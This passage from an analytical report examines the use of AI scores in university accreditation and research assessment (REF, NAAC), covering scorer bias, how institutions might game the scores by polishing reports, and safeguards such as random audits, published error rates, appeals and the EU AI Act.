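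Four thousand runs are enough to measure the bias, though. Suppose that half the raters see a report under one university's name and half see it under another's, and that changing the name shifts the average score by 0.3 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference with forty raters is $\sqrt{1/20+1/20}$, or 0.32, so chance could easily produce or hide a gap of that size. With four thousand, the standard error is 0.03, which is small enough to make the gap clear.

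The North Carolina experiment had only 43 students, whereas Howell and colleagues collected 402,500 responses from a model that retained no memory of the paper between responses. No human reviewer could repeatedly judge the same paper without remembering it, so bias is much easier to detect in a single model than in a panel.

A model's bias is harder for a college to escape than a human panel's. If a model takes off a point for non-native phrasing, it does so for every college that writes that way, at every assessment. Human panels differ in their prejudices, so a college marked down by one may do better with the next.

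Suppose each panel wrongly fails 30 per cent of good colleges, and the panels' mistakes are independent. Then 2.7 per cent of good colleges would fail three assessments in a row. If a model wrongly fails 30 per cent of good colleges because of how their reports are written, nearly all of those colleges will fail all three times unless they change the reports. Applying to a different accreditor won't help them if it uses the same model.

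## How can an institution raise its AI score without improving?

A college can raise its AI score by rewriting its report, whether it lost marks for phrasing or deserved its low score. Lecturers can't do this with student ratings, because they don't write their own evaluations. But human assessors have read institutions' accounts of themselves for decades, and they had trouble judging well-written ones long before anyone used AI.

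### Good departments and good writing

Inglis and colleagues could account for 59 per cent of the variation in the REF panels' 2021 grades using just the topics that software identified in departments' statements. Kousha and colleagues report that this share rose only to 69 per cent when the analysis also included official figures on research income, doctoral degrees and staff numbers.

A department with a new laboratory will write about its laboratory, so topics and quality would be correlated even if every statement were honest. The analysis had no independent measure of how good each department was, so it can't separate the effect of topics from that of quality, or show that the panels were mostly grading prose.

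Kousha and colleagues describe two studies of the 2014 round with the same ambiguity. In one, of 98 business and management statements, higher-ranked universities used more language of stability and confidence, though they also had more to be confident about, while lower-ranked ones wrote more about development and change. In the other, of 1,911 statements, departments that used key equality and diversity terms tended to get higher scores. Imitation seems more plausible here, since adding a paragraph on equality is much easier than changing whom a department promotes.

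The next REF will depend more heavily on such documents. Officials first proposed a questionnaire-style template focused on "demonstrable outcomes" (Haldane, 2026, *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?*). Under the final rules, each university submits a 10,000-word statement and each unit (roughly a department) submits another. One reason for the change is that panellists in a pilot reached reasonable agreement on only a few of the indicators they tried, according to Times Higher Education's *Greater research integrity focus ‘likely for REF 2029’*.

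The environment section now counts for 20 per cent of the overall result, up from 15 per cent in 2021, and the university's statement counts for 60 per cent of that section. The statement, which nobody scored in 2021, will therefore determine 12 per cent of the overall result. REF 2029 (2026) published the templates in November 2026, which gives universities two years to work on their answers.

In Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* (2026), a professor at a Russell Group university predicts that AI polishing will lead to "indistinguishable submissions that all follow the expected formula". If so, the panels will find it harder to tell strong departments from weak ones, though the weak ones may not overtake the strong.

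### Copied accreditation reports

In a cruder case from India, National Law University Odisha submitted two of another law university's pages to NAAC, and one of them still called the university "NLUD", the abbreviation for the university in Delhi. Legally India quotes an insider who was certain that NAAC would reject the report, but the university had its accreditation by 2018, according to the site's article *NLSIU revamps copy-pasted NAAC submission* (2018).

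Most of the copied text described committees and officers' powers, which may be much the same at both universities. The copying probably saved time without raising the score.

The 2018 article describes how staff at a law school in Bangalore ran a draft report on the campus's trees and solar panels through a plagiarism checker. The checker matched 47 per cent of the text to other sources, including websites about plants, and the school rewrote the report before submitting it. The checker compared only wording, so it couldn't verify what the report said about the campus. An AI writing tool makes such a check less useful because it can describe the trees in new words whether or not they exist.

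### What goes with a high ChatGPT score

The best evidence about the wording that AI scorers favour comes from research articles. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, used 99,277 articles that universities had submitted to the 2021 REF. They averaged the scores of three ChatGPT models, which saw only titles and abstracts. Then they compared these scores with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level of each abstract, an estimate of how many years of schooling a reader needs:

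$$\text{grade}=0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

An abstract that averages 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 17.8. Splitting its sentences to average 15 words lowers the grade level to 13.9 without changing the research.

Abstracts with a higher grade level got significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 fields and lower ones in one. Experts' scores rose with complexity in nine fields and fell in six, including philosophy and modern languages. The table shows rank correlations between complexity and each kind of score in some of the fields with the clearest differences.

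| Field | ChatGPT's scores | Experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | .329 | .124 |
| Psychology | .294 | .137 |
| Allied health professions | .291 | .072 |
| Public health | .218 | .037 |
| Engineering | .215 | .073 |
| Chemistry | .212 | .083 |

The experts' column needs some caution. The engineering and chemistry scores are again departmental averages, which weakens any correlation with the features of a single abstract. The first four rows use scores for individual articles, 500 in each field, but these are Thelwall's own estimates of what the articles deserved, and Thelwall is an information scientist, not a clinician.

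Random error is another possible explanation, since ChatGPT's scores average many runs and a single person's do not. Random error multiplies a score's correlations with everything else by roughly the square root of the score's reliability. For random error alone to explain the gap in clinical medicine, the expert scores would have to be only $(.124/.329)^2$, or about 14 per cent, as reliable as ChatGPT's. That seems too low, even for one person working outside their own field. Random error also can't explain why experts' scores fell with complexity in philosophy.

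ChatGPT therefore probably favours complex wording more than experts do, but the effect is modest, since a correlation of .2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in ranks. Longer abstracts don't reliably score higher. They tended to get higher scores from ChatGPT in 22 fields but lower ones in seven, including clinical medicine. In fields where experts' scores varied significantly with length, shorter abstracts mostly scored higher.

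Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, compiled 282 three-word phrases that usually signal a claim to novelty. They found at least one of these phrases in 17.5 per cent of abstracts from nearly the same set of articles, and those abstracts scored about 0.1 points higher on the four-point scale.

ChatGPT also gave separate scores for originality, significance and rigour. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality but only 0.002 higher for rigour. We would expect this if the model accepted authors' claims of novelty, but also if it correctly recognised original research and researchers tended to call such work new.

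It is unclear whether experts reward the same claims. ChatGPT ranked abstracts with novelty phrases more favourably than departmental grades did in 33 of the 34 fields. But all articles from a department get the same departmental grade, whether or not they are original, so ChatGPT would seem to favour novelty claims more than experts do even if all the claims were true.

A smaller study that Kousha and Thelwall cite compared humans and ChatGPT on 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Humans were more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers rated as more novel, but ChatGPT was not more likely to choose them. Perhaps models' scores reflect claims of novelty rather than novelty itself, although choosing proposals is a rather different task from scoring published articles.

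Neither study of abstracts can show that changing the words would change the score. But several smaller experiments that Kousha and Thelwall cite show that deliberate rewriting can raise AI review scores when the research stays the same. Most of these experiments used papers from machine learning and related fields, and the effect varied between models.

The same is probably true of accreditation reports, though this is an inference. ChatGPT already gives most REF environment statements close to full marks, so their scores have little room to rise. But when an assessor uses the scores only to rank departments, a tenth of a point can move a department past several others.

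### When polishing costs almost nothing

In the earlier model of effort, a unit of quality adds $a$ points to the score, a unit of presentation adds $b$, and $k$ measures how easy presentation is to produce. Presentation supplies the share $b^2k/(a^2+b^2k)$ of the score, which is 20 per cent when $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and $k=1$. If AI writing tools let an institution produce the same presentation with a tenth of the effort, $k$ rises to 10 and the share rises to $2.5/3.5$, or about 71 per cent.

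With a reward of 1 per point, the institution's score rises from 1.25 to 3.5 while its effort on quality stays at 1. A rival without the tools would have to raise its effort on quality from 1 to 3.25 to match that score.

The tenfold saving and the value of $b$ are both invented. The next table shows how much the share depends on them, with $a$ still at 1.

| Points per unit of presentation ($b$) | Old cost ($k=1$) | Three times cheaper ($k=3$) | Ten times cheaper ($k=10$) |
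|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 38% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 36% | 63% | 85% |

Because $b$ is squared, halving a scorer's sensitivity to presentation offsets a fourfold drop in the effort that presentation takes. But writing tools raise $k$, and if AI scorers respond to style more than experts do, replacing the experts with AI also raises $b$.

The model has no maximum score, and the hundredth round of polishing adds as many points as the first, so it overestimates how much polishing can raise a score. It also gives no reason to expect worse teaching. In one version of the model, presentation crowds out real work, but that seems less relevant here than it was for lecturers who drill their students for an exam, because AI tools save staff time.

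Companies already sell tools for this work. Eklavvya's *NAAC Accreditation Evidence From Your Exam Data* advertises an AI agent that collects records from a university's exam system and other databases, matches them to the accreditor's criteria and, after every semester, lists what is missing. The agent then drafts the narrative, citing a source document for each figure. University staff approve the text, and the agent submits nothing itself.

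If the product works as advertised, part of the resulting gain is deserved. For example, a university that handles students' requests for re-marking promptly but can't find the log would get credit for its promptness. In the model, this is closer to a rise in $a$ than in $k$, because the score would follow quality more closely.

British universities are writing rules for similar uses. LSE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* lets staff at the London School of Economics use AI for first drafts of environment statements if people verify and edit the drafts and keep a record of the prompts. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI for editorial drafting and for modelling possible submissions, but not for decisions about research quality or what to submit. HEPI's *Generative AI and the REF*, an article from a higher education think tank,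 says too much of the use elsewhere happens "under the radar".

Unequal access could matter more than the average saving. Richard Watermeyer, who leads the REF-AI team that studied 16 universities, says in the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* that the competitive advantage from these tools depends on a university's resources and expertise. But staff at newer universities, which have much less to spend on the REF, tended to be more enthusiastic than other staff. A cheap tool may narrow the gap if it can replace the specialist writers that only rich universities could once pay for.

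The study can't show which effect is larger. Wonkhe's *Before we automate REF there are three issues* points out that half of the interviewees came from Russell Group universities, which make up only about 15 per cent of the institutions that take part.

Equal access wouldn't solve the problem for every kind of score. If all universities polish their statements equally well, a ranking may hardly change. But NAAC plans a fixed pass mark, and if every college's score rises by five points, some that should have failed will pass.

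### Practising on the examiner

An institution can run a draft report through a model like the official one, revise it and run it again before submitting anything. Kousha and colleagues suggest a similar use of ChatGPT, for informal feedback on draft environment statements. An institution that does this may find a real gap in its evidence or a wording that happens to score well. Lecturers have less chance to test changes this way, because they usually learn how students rated a course when it is over. They can run a survey halfway through, but by then the class has formed an opinion, and next year's class may want something else.

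The possible gain depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose a university has $n$ equally truthful drafts, and wording alone makes their official scores vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. It submits the draft that its practice model likes best. If the two models' reactions to wording correlate at $\rho$, and the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain over a randomly chosen draft is

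$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws usually lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten drafts and 2.51 for a hundred. With $\sigma=0.1$ points and $\rho=.8$, the university gains about 0.12 points from ten drafts and 0.20 from a hundred. A lecturer who wanted to compare ten styles of teaching would need ten classes.

If $\rho$ were zero, practising would be useless. Nobody seems to have measured it for accreditation reports, but it is probably well above zero, since Hardy and Kim found that different models tend to make the same errors about lessons. A university might therefore gain from practising even if the accreditor kept the name of its model secret.

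Universities can respond precisely to a rule they know in advance. In the 2021 REF, a submission with fewer than 20 full-time-equivalent staff needed two case studies of its research impact, and each further 15 staff required another. *Panel member fears that staff contracts may have changed*, in Research Professional News, reports an analysis by Kerridge, who found that submission sizes peaked just below these thresholds. A submission was seven times more likely to be within one post below a threshold than within one post above it.

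Universities had to submit all eligible staff, and Kerridge feared that some had changed people's contracts to make them ineligible. This evidence concerns a published rule rather than AI, but a model that a university can run itself is close to a published rule. The university can test which sentences would earn it another half star, which the members of a human panel couldn't tell it exactly.

Experts who tested automation for an earlier REF advised against using AI in the next round, and the headline of Research Professional News' *Automation brings only ‘minor advantages’ to peer review* includes their warning that AI "could be gamed".

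There doesn't yet seem to be a documented case of a university tailoring a report to an official AI scorer, partly because there are few such scorers. India's system had not launched by late 2026. In Times Higher Education's *REF 'not the place' to experiment with AI assessment* (2026), Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the bodies that run the UK's REF, says the exercise is "not the place to experiment" with AI because so much money is at stake. Firth says even the round after 2029 won't adopt anything radically different without testing it first.

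The nearest cases are universities that use AI to score their own papers before choosing which to submit. They are trying to predict a human panel's judgment, so a model that overrates impressive wording would cost them money. But if the panel also used AI, the universities could use the same tools to look for papers that the panel's model would overrate.

### Easy grades and checkable claims

Some methods of raising student evaluations don't work on a model that reads documents. The model doesn't receive grades, so lecturers can't raise its scores by grading generously, and staff can't coach it as they coached the students at Kingston.

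An assessor can also check a report against other records. If a university claims £5 million of research income, for example, the assessor can look at its accounts, whereas no record can establish that a student who ticked 5 should have ticked 4. The audit guidance for REF 2021 was meant to ensure that submitted data were "accurate, verifiable and robust". Software could make such comparisons much faster than people.

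Inventing a figure is therefore a risky way to raise a score. A flattering description is much safer, because no database records whether a department's seminars are "vibrant". Simon Green of the University of Salford, who sat on a panel in the REF's environment pilot, told Times Higher Education that misrepresentation in a narrative will be hard to prove unless an audit finds a technical breach.

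Easy grades can also affect an AI score indirectly, by changing the evidence the score is based on. According to Eklavvya, India's National Board of Accreditation (NBA), which accredits engineering programmes, expects each programme to set targets for what students should achieve in a course and to show whether they met them. The programme calculates the result from its own exams and coursework.

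Suppose 62 out of 100 students reach a target of 60 marks, and another ten score between 57 and 59. Giving every student three extra marks would raise the success rate from 62 to 72 per cent. Each figure would match the university's records, because the records would already contain the raised marks.

No study has yet shown universities marking more generously to raise an AI score. But the incentive is broader than it was with student ratings, which gave a generous marker an advantage over stricter colleagues. A higher AI score benefits the whole programme, so those colleagues have less reason to object.

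## Which safeguards would keep an AI score informative?

Universities have spent years trying to correct flaws in student ratings, and researchers have tested one remedy, warning students about bias, in several experiments. Whether such remedies would help with AI scores depends on why they worked or failed with students.

### Warning raters about bias

In *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (2019), Peterson, Biederman and colleagues added a paragraph to the rating form in four large introductory courses at Iowa State University, two taught by women and two by men. The paragraph explained that students rate women and instructors of colour lower even when the teaching is just as good, and asked students to resist stereotypes. The researchers randomly assigned students within each course to this form or the usual one. On five-point scales, students who got the added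 paragraph rated the women 0.41 points higher overall and 0.30 higher for effectiveness than students who got the usual form, and rated the women's courses 0.51 higher. The men's ratings hardly differed between the two forms.

These gains are about as large as the gap between the two names in the North Carolina online course, but they come from only two women and 159 students. Peterson and colleagues thought some students might have added points to offset the prejudice they expected from other students, and feared the paragraph would lose its effect once students saw it on every form.

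Later trials of bias warnings justify that caution. Mitchem, Rupnow and Jaeger (2025), in *Replication of an Intervention to Mitigate Gender Bias in Student Evaluations*, tested a warning across a biology department for three semesters. It sometimes raised women's scores but often had no effect. Kim, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias intervention messaging in student evaluations of teaching*, report that Genetin and colleagues found no significant effect in an American trial with about 400 instructors. In Kim and colleagues' own trial, with 185 Australian volunteers, the warning lowered ratings overall, and female students responded to it by giving lower ratings to men from English-speaking backgrounds.

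The content of the message may matter. *Reducing discrimination in the field* (Boring and Philippe, 2021) compared two emails sent to students at a French university. An email that only asked students not to discriminate had no significant effect. A longer one added evidence that earlier students at the university, especially men, had rated female teachers lower even though those teachers' students did equally well in the exam. This email raised women's scores by about 0.30 points on a four-point scale. Women whose students learned more seem to have gained more, which suggests that the ratings became more accurate as well as higher.

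However, the estimate relies heavily on the comparison campuses. The gap between men's and women's scores fell by 0.09 points on the two campuses with the longer email and grew by 0.11 on the two campuses with no email. The gap had also grown at the same time the year before, so the comparison is reasonable, but four campuses is a very small sample.

In Spain, a message that blamed male students backfired. Ayllón and Zamora (2025), in *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching*, randomly divided the University of Girona's 14,164 students into three groups. One group got a link to a video about unconscious bias in general and rated male lecturers about 0.07 points lower, which narrowed the gap. Another group's video said that the bias often comes from male students. Male students in that group rated female lecturers even lower than male students who got no video, mainly in nursing and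 in education and psychology, where men are a minority. The French email cited figures from the students' own university, while the Spanish video cited general research. That may explain the different results, but so might many other differences between the studies.

Students can ignore a warning, resent it or get used to it. Resentment shouldn't be a problem with a model, nor should familiarity if each session starts fresh. But a model may still fail to comply, as both models did when Jadhav and colleagues told them to ignore non-native phrasing. It could also overcorrect, as students can.

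An accreditor can at least test for this kind of backlash before any college gets a score, by running thousands of altered reports through each version of the prompt. The researchers at Girona discovered the backlash in actual ratings of lecturers.

### Correcting the score afterwards

Another remedy is to predict each class's rating from features such as class size and expected grade, then judge the teacher by the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. The non-profit IDEA says its proprietary rating system accounts for many biases, though the KU Center for Teaching Excellence advises readers to keep IDEA's stake in the system in mind when IDEA defends student ratings.

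Correcting for grades is especially risky, because good teaching can raise grades as well as ratings. In the earlier equations, the rating is $S=aQ+bX+\varepsilon$ and the average grade is $G=cQ+X$, where $Q$ is quality and $X$ is leniency. Suppose that $Q$ and $X$ are independent and each have a variance of 1. The slope of ratings on grades is then

$$\lambda=\frac{ac+b}{c^2+1}$$

With the invented values $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and $c=0.5$, the slope is 0.8, and the corrected rating is

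$$S-0.8G=0.6Q-0.3X+\varepsilon$$

The university's correction has replaced a bias in favour of lenient markers with an equally strong bias against them. A unit of leniency used to raise the rating half as much as a unit of quality did, and now lowers it half as much as a unit of quality raises it.

The correction for leniency fails because the university can't observe the effect of leniency separately from that of good teaching. With an AI score, an accreditor can often separate the effect of a report's style from that of its facts. It can rewrite the report in a different style, keep the facts the same and score both versions. The difference between the scores measures the effect of style, and the accreditor can subtract it.

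This method doesn't work for wealth, because adding £10 million of income to a report changes the substance of its claims about the university. The accreditor would also have to repeat the measurement for each new model and type of document, since the style penalties that Jadhav and colleagues found in essays nearly disappeared in mathematics.

### Using more than one kind of evidence

The Kansas centre developed a rubric that helps departments combine student ratings with other evidence suited to their discipline. The centre describes it as "a framework for thinking about teaching, not a rigid measurement tool". Committees may still rely mainly on student ratings if they are the only evidence that comes as a single number.

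Extra evidence helps most when its errors differ from those of the ratings. Suppose that two measures each correlate at $r$ with learning and at $\rho$ with each other. If both are on the same scale, their average correlates with learning at

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

With $r=.2$, the average reaches .28 if the two measures are unrelated, but only .21 if they correlate at .8. A second observer who likes the same smooth lectures as the students adds very little. A second LLM also adds very little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as the models in Hardy and Kim's study tended to.

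A human panel should add more if its members form their own opinions. *Towards Responsible Use of AI in External Quality Assurance* (Dolgopolova, 2026) reports a survey of 79 experts who review educational institutions for Estonia's quality agency. Only 20 said they never used AI. Some 42 per cent used it to analyse institutions' self-evaluations, and 49 per cent used it for the review report. Much of this was probably translation and proofreading, which the experts valued most. But if reviewers ask a model which parts of a self-evaluation look weak, their agreement with an AI score is no longer independent evidence that the score is right.

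### Keeping the score out of the decision

A more drastic remedy is to stop using ratings to judge teachers. In June 2018, the arbitrator Kaplan settled a dispute between Ryerson University in Toronto and its faculty association. *Should student evaluations be used in tenure and promotion?* (Goldblatt Partners, 2018), a summary by the association's lawyers, quotes Kaplan's view that ratings are "imperfect at best and biased and unreliable at worst" as a measure of teaching.

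Kaplan ordered the parties to change their collective agreement so that the university could no longer use survey results to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure. Letters also had to replace the numerical scale, according to the *Memorandum of Understanding* from Toronto Metropolitan University (formerly Ryerson). Letters are harder to average, though a committee could still convert them to numbers. Sakinofsky explains in *Limiting Use of Student Evaluations in Contracts* that the university may still use the results as information about students' experience.

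The ruling restricts ratings to roughly the use their early developers intended and removes much of the reason to game them. In the earlier model of effort, removing the reward eliminates work on presentation, but it also eliminates the extra effort on quality. Using a biased rating only as feedback reduces the damage it does but doesn't remove the bias.

An accreditor can't apply this remedy fully, because it has to decide whether each college passes. It can let AI help with the work and leave the decision to people, as accreditors' associations recommend. CHEA's *News from the Council for Higher Education Accreditation* (2025) lists an American association's principles: people should control decisions; institutions should present only verifiable data as fact; accreditors should be open about their use of AI and protect sensitive material; and an authoritative source should vet the systems'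 reliability.

ENQA, the European association of quality agencies, has announced its *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in External QA*. The announcement lists fitness for purpose, transparency and human oversight among the topics they cover. The guidelines are not binding, and ENQA won't check whether agencies follow them.

Individual accreditors set different limits on AI. The Greek agency HAHE (2026) forbids its accreditation council to use AI, "directly or indirectly", to reach conclusions about compliance. Universities must disclose how they used AI in their proposals, and must not use it to simulate the views of students or other stakeholders. The accreditor FIBAA (2026) lets AI help assess evidence if experts check the output, but does not let it determine the outcome. NECHE's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Accreditation Process*, a proposed policy from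 New England, would require colleges to describe their use of AI in the introduction to their reports.

*Artificial intelligence for quality assurance in higher education* (Isaifan and Hasna, 2026) proposes a stage-by-stage model from Qatar's accreditor. The model allows AI to find missing sections, compare figures across documents and highlight "gaps or weak evidence", but not to score anything or take part in the panel's deliberations.

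Highlighting weak evidence is close to scoring, though. If a model flags four of a college's 40 programmes, the panel will look harder at those four and may never examine a fifth that the model missed. In Ontario, the AI assistant found only one of the three shortcomings the human panel identified. Accreditors therefore need to know how often their AI is wrong, even if it never issues a verdict. FIBAA tells staff to report suspected errors, but neither FIBAA nor HAHE requires anyone to measure the error rate.

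### Random visits and published error rates

An accreditor can measure the AI score's error rate by visiting some colleges at random and comparing the visitors' findings with the score. Targeted checks, such as NAAC's re-examination of surprising grades, find more problems per visit, but they can't show how many ordinary colleges pass when they should fail.

If NAAC visited a random 5 per cent of the colleges it would have to assess each year, it would make about 445 visits. They would take about 4,000 working days, compared with 80,000 for visiting every college. If the visitors judged 10 per cent of the verdicts to be wrong, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

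So few visits would do little to deter fraud. Suppose that a weak college can pass only by inventing evidence, that passing is worth five years of accreditation, and that getting caught costs it that accreditation plus a three-year ban. If $p$ is the chance of getting caught, fraud pays on average when

$$5(1-p)>3p$$

or whenever $p$ is below 62.5 per cent. Even this overstates the deterrent, because a college that couldn't pass honestly loses little when NAAC bans it from applying. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be worth 19 times as much as the accreditation. Random visits are therefore a good way to measure errors but a poor way to prevent cheating. Automatic comparisons with official records can cover every college, so they are a better deterrent for claims about money or staff numbers.

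An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of institution. Suppose a model wrongly fails 5 per cent of good colleges that write in their first language and 30 per cent of those that write in their second. If the first group is four times as large, the overall rate is 10 per cent, which might look acceptable. Accreditors should therefore publish separate rates for different types of institution, and visit enough colleges of each type to estimate them. The visits have to include colleges that the model failed, so that accreditors can find those it failed wrongly.

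Sending only the difficult cases to people is cheaper but can miss consistent bias. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes an exam-marking project in which AI agreed with the benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time and automatically referred low-confidence answers to people. But a model that penalises every non-native writer may give them all low marks with high confidence, so their answers would not be referred.

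### Results that the institution doesn't write

Visitors can be wrong too, so an accreditor should also check its AI scores against results that neither the model nor the college produces. For teaching, students' performance in later courses is a good check if other teachers set and mark the exams. For whole institutions, national licensing exam results could be used in subjects such as nursing, adjusted for how strong the students were when they arrived. A college's own pass rate is much less useful because the college can raise it by marking generously.

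These results are noisy, but the accreditor only needs to find out whether colleges with higher AI scores tend to have better results, which doesn't require an accurate figure for each college. If the true correlation is .2, a sample of about 200 colleges would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting the relationship. India has more than enough colleges for this, but a small country might have to pool several years of results.

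The accreditor would have to repeat the test, because colleges learn what raises the score. If scores rise every year while licensing results stay flat, or if the correlation between them shrinks, gaming is a likely cause. An outcome is a better check on the score when little else depends on it. If the accreditor starts to judge colleges by licensing results, for example, colleges will have a reason to drill students for the exam or discourage weak students from taking it.

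### Appeals and secret criteria

BFUG (2025), a presentation on the revised European standards for quality assurance, distinguishes complaints about a review's process from appeals against its outcome. A college might complain that the accreditor never gave the model one of the college's files, or appeal because the model misjudged a file it received. Running the same model again would be a poor way to handle an appeal, because a model as consistent as Gemma would usually repeat its mistake. A person who hasn't seen the score should judge the evidence instead.

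Appeals also correct only scores that are too low, because no college will appeal against a pass it didn't deserve. Of the safeguards here, only random visits would reveal many undeserved passes.

A college needs to know how the accreditor reached its score to appeal effectively, but the more it knows, the more easily it can tailor its next report. Keeping this secret prevents only some of the gaming, since a college can practise on a similar model, and it also stops honest colleges from learning what to improve. A sensible compromise is to publish the criteria, the model and its error rates, but keep secret which claims the accreditor will check and which colleges it will visit, much as exam boards publish the syllabus but not the questions.

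Schoolteachers in Houston sued over value-added scores whose whole calculation was secret. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that between 2011–12 and 2015–16, the scores counted for a significant part of teachers' evaluations, and the district could dismiss teachers based on those evaluations. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret.

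In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), the judge accepted that an employer's wish to quantify performance is not "inherently objectionable". The problem was that the company's secrecy conflicted with the teachers' constitutional right to due process. *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) quotes the court's view that when a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy".

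The district settled that October and, according to a press release from the teachers' union AFT, agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they couldn't independently test or challenge. The case doesn't show that American courts consider such scores too inaccurate to use. Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) lists a Tennessee case in which a court upheld them as a blunt but permissible tool. A college that lost its accreditation might also need a different legal argument, because the Houston teachers relied on their rights as public employees.

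LLM scores are easier to check than the Houston scores were, if the accreditor discloses the model, the prompt and the documents. A college can then run the calculation itself, even though nobody can fully explain why the model produced a particular number. The accreditor could disclose the exact prompt after each decision and use a new one in the next round, so that colleges would gain less from practicing on the old one. It would also have to keep the old version of the model available. Otherwise, a college might be unable to check its score after the supplier releases an update.

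### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. Annex III lists these uses, which include evaluating workers' performance, informing decisions about promotion or dismissal, deciding university admissions and assessing what students have learned. Suppliers of such a system must manage its risks, check its data for possible bias, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer must tell staff before using such a system on them, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

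These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) postponed them for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. This could help a university check whether an AI score penalises lecturers from a particular ethnic group. Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI that infers emotions from people's faces or voices at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. A system that rated lecturers' enthusiasm from video recordings would probably break this ban.

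An AI score for a whole university seems to fall outside the Act's high-risk list, because the entries on education and employment concern decisions about individuals. European accreditors' restrictions on such scores therefore come mostly from their own policies. The distinction is less clear for smaller units. If only one person teaches a course, a score for the course is also a score for the lecturer, and a university that uses it to decide on a promotion would struggle to argue that the Act doesn't apply.
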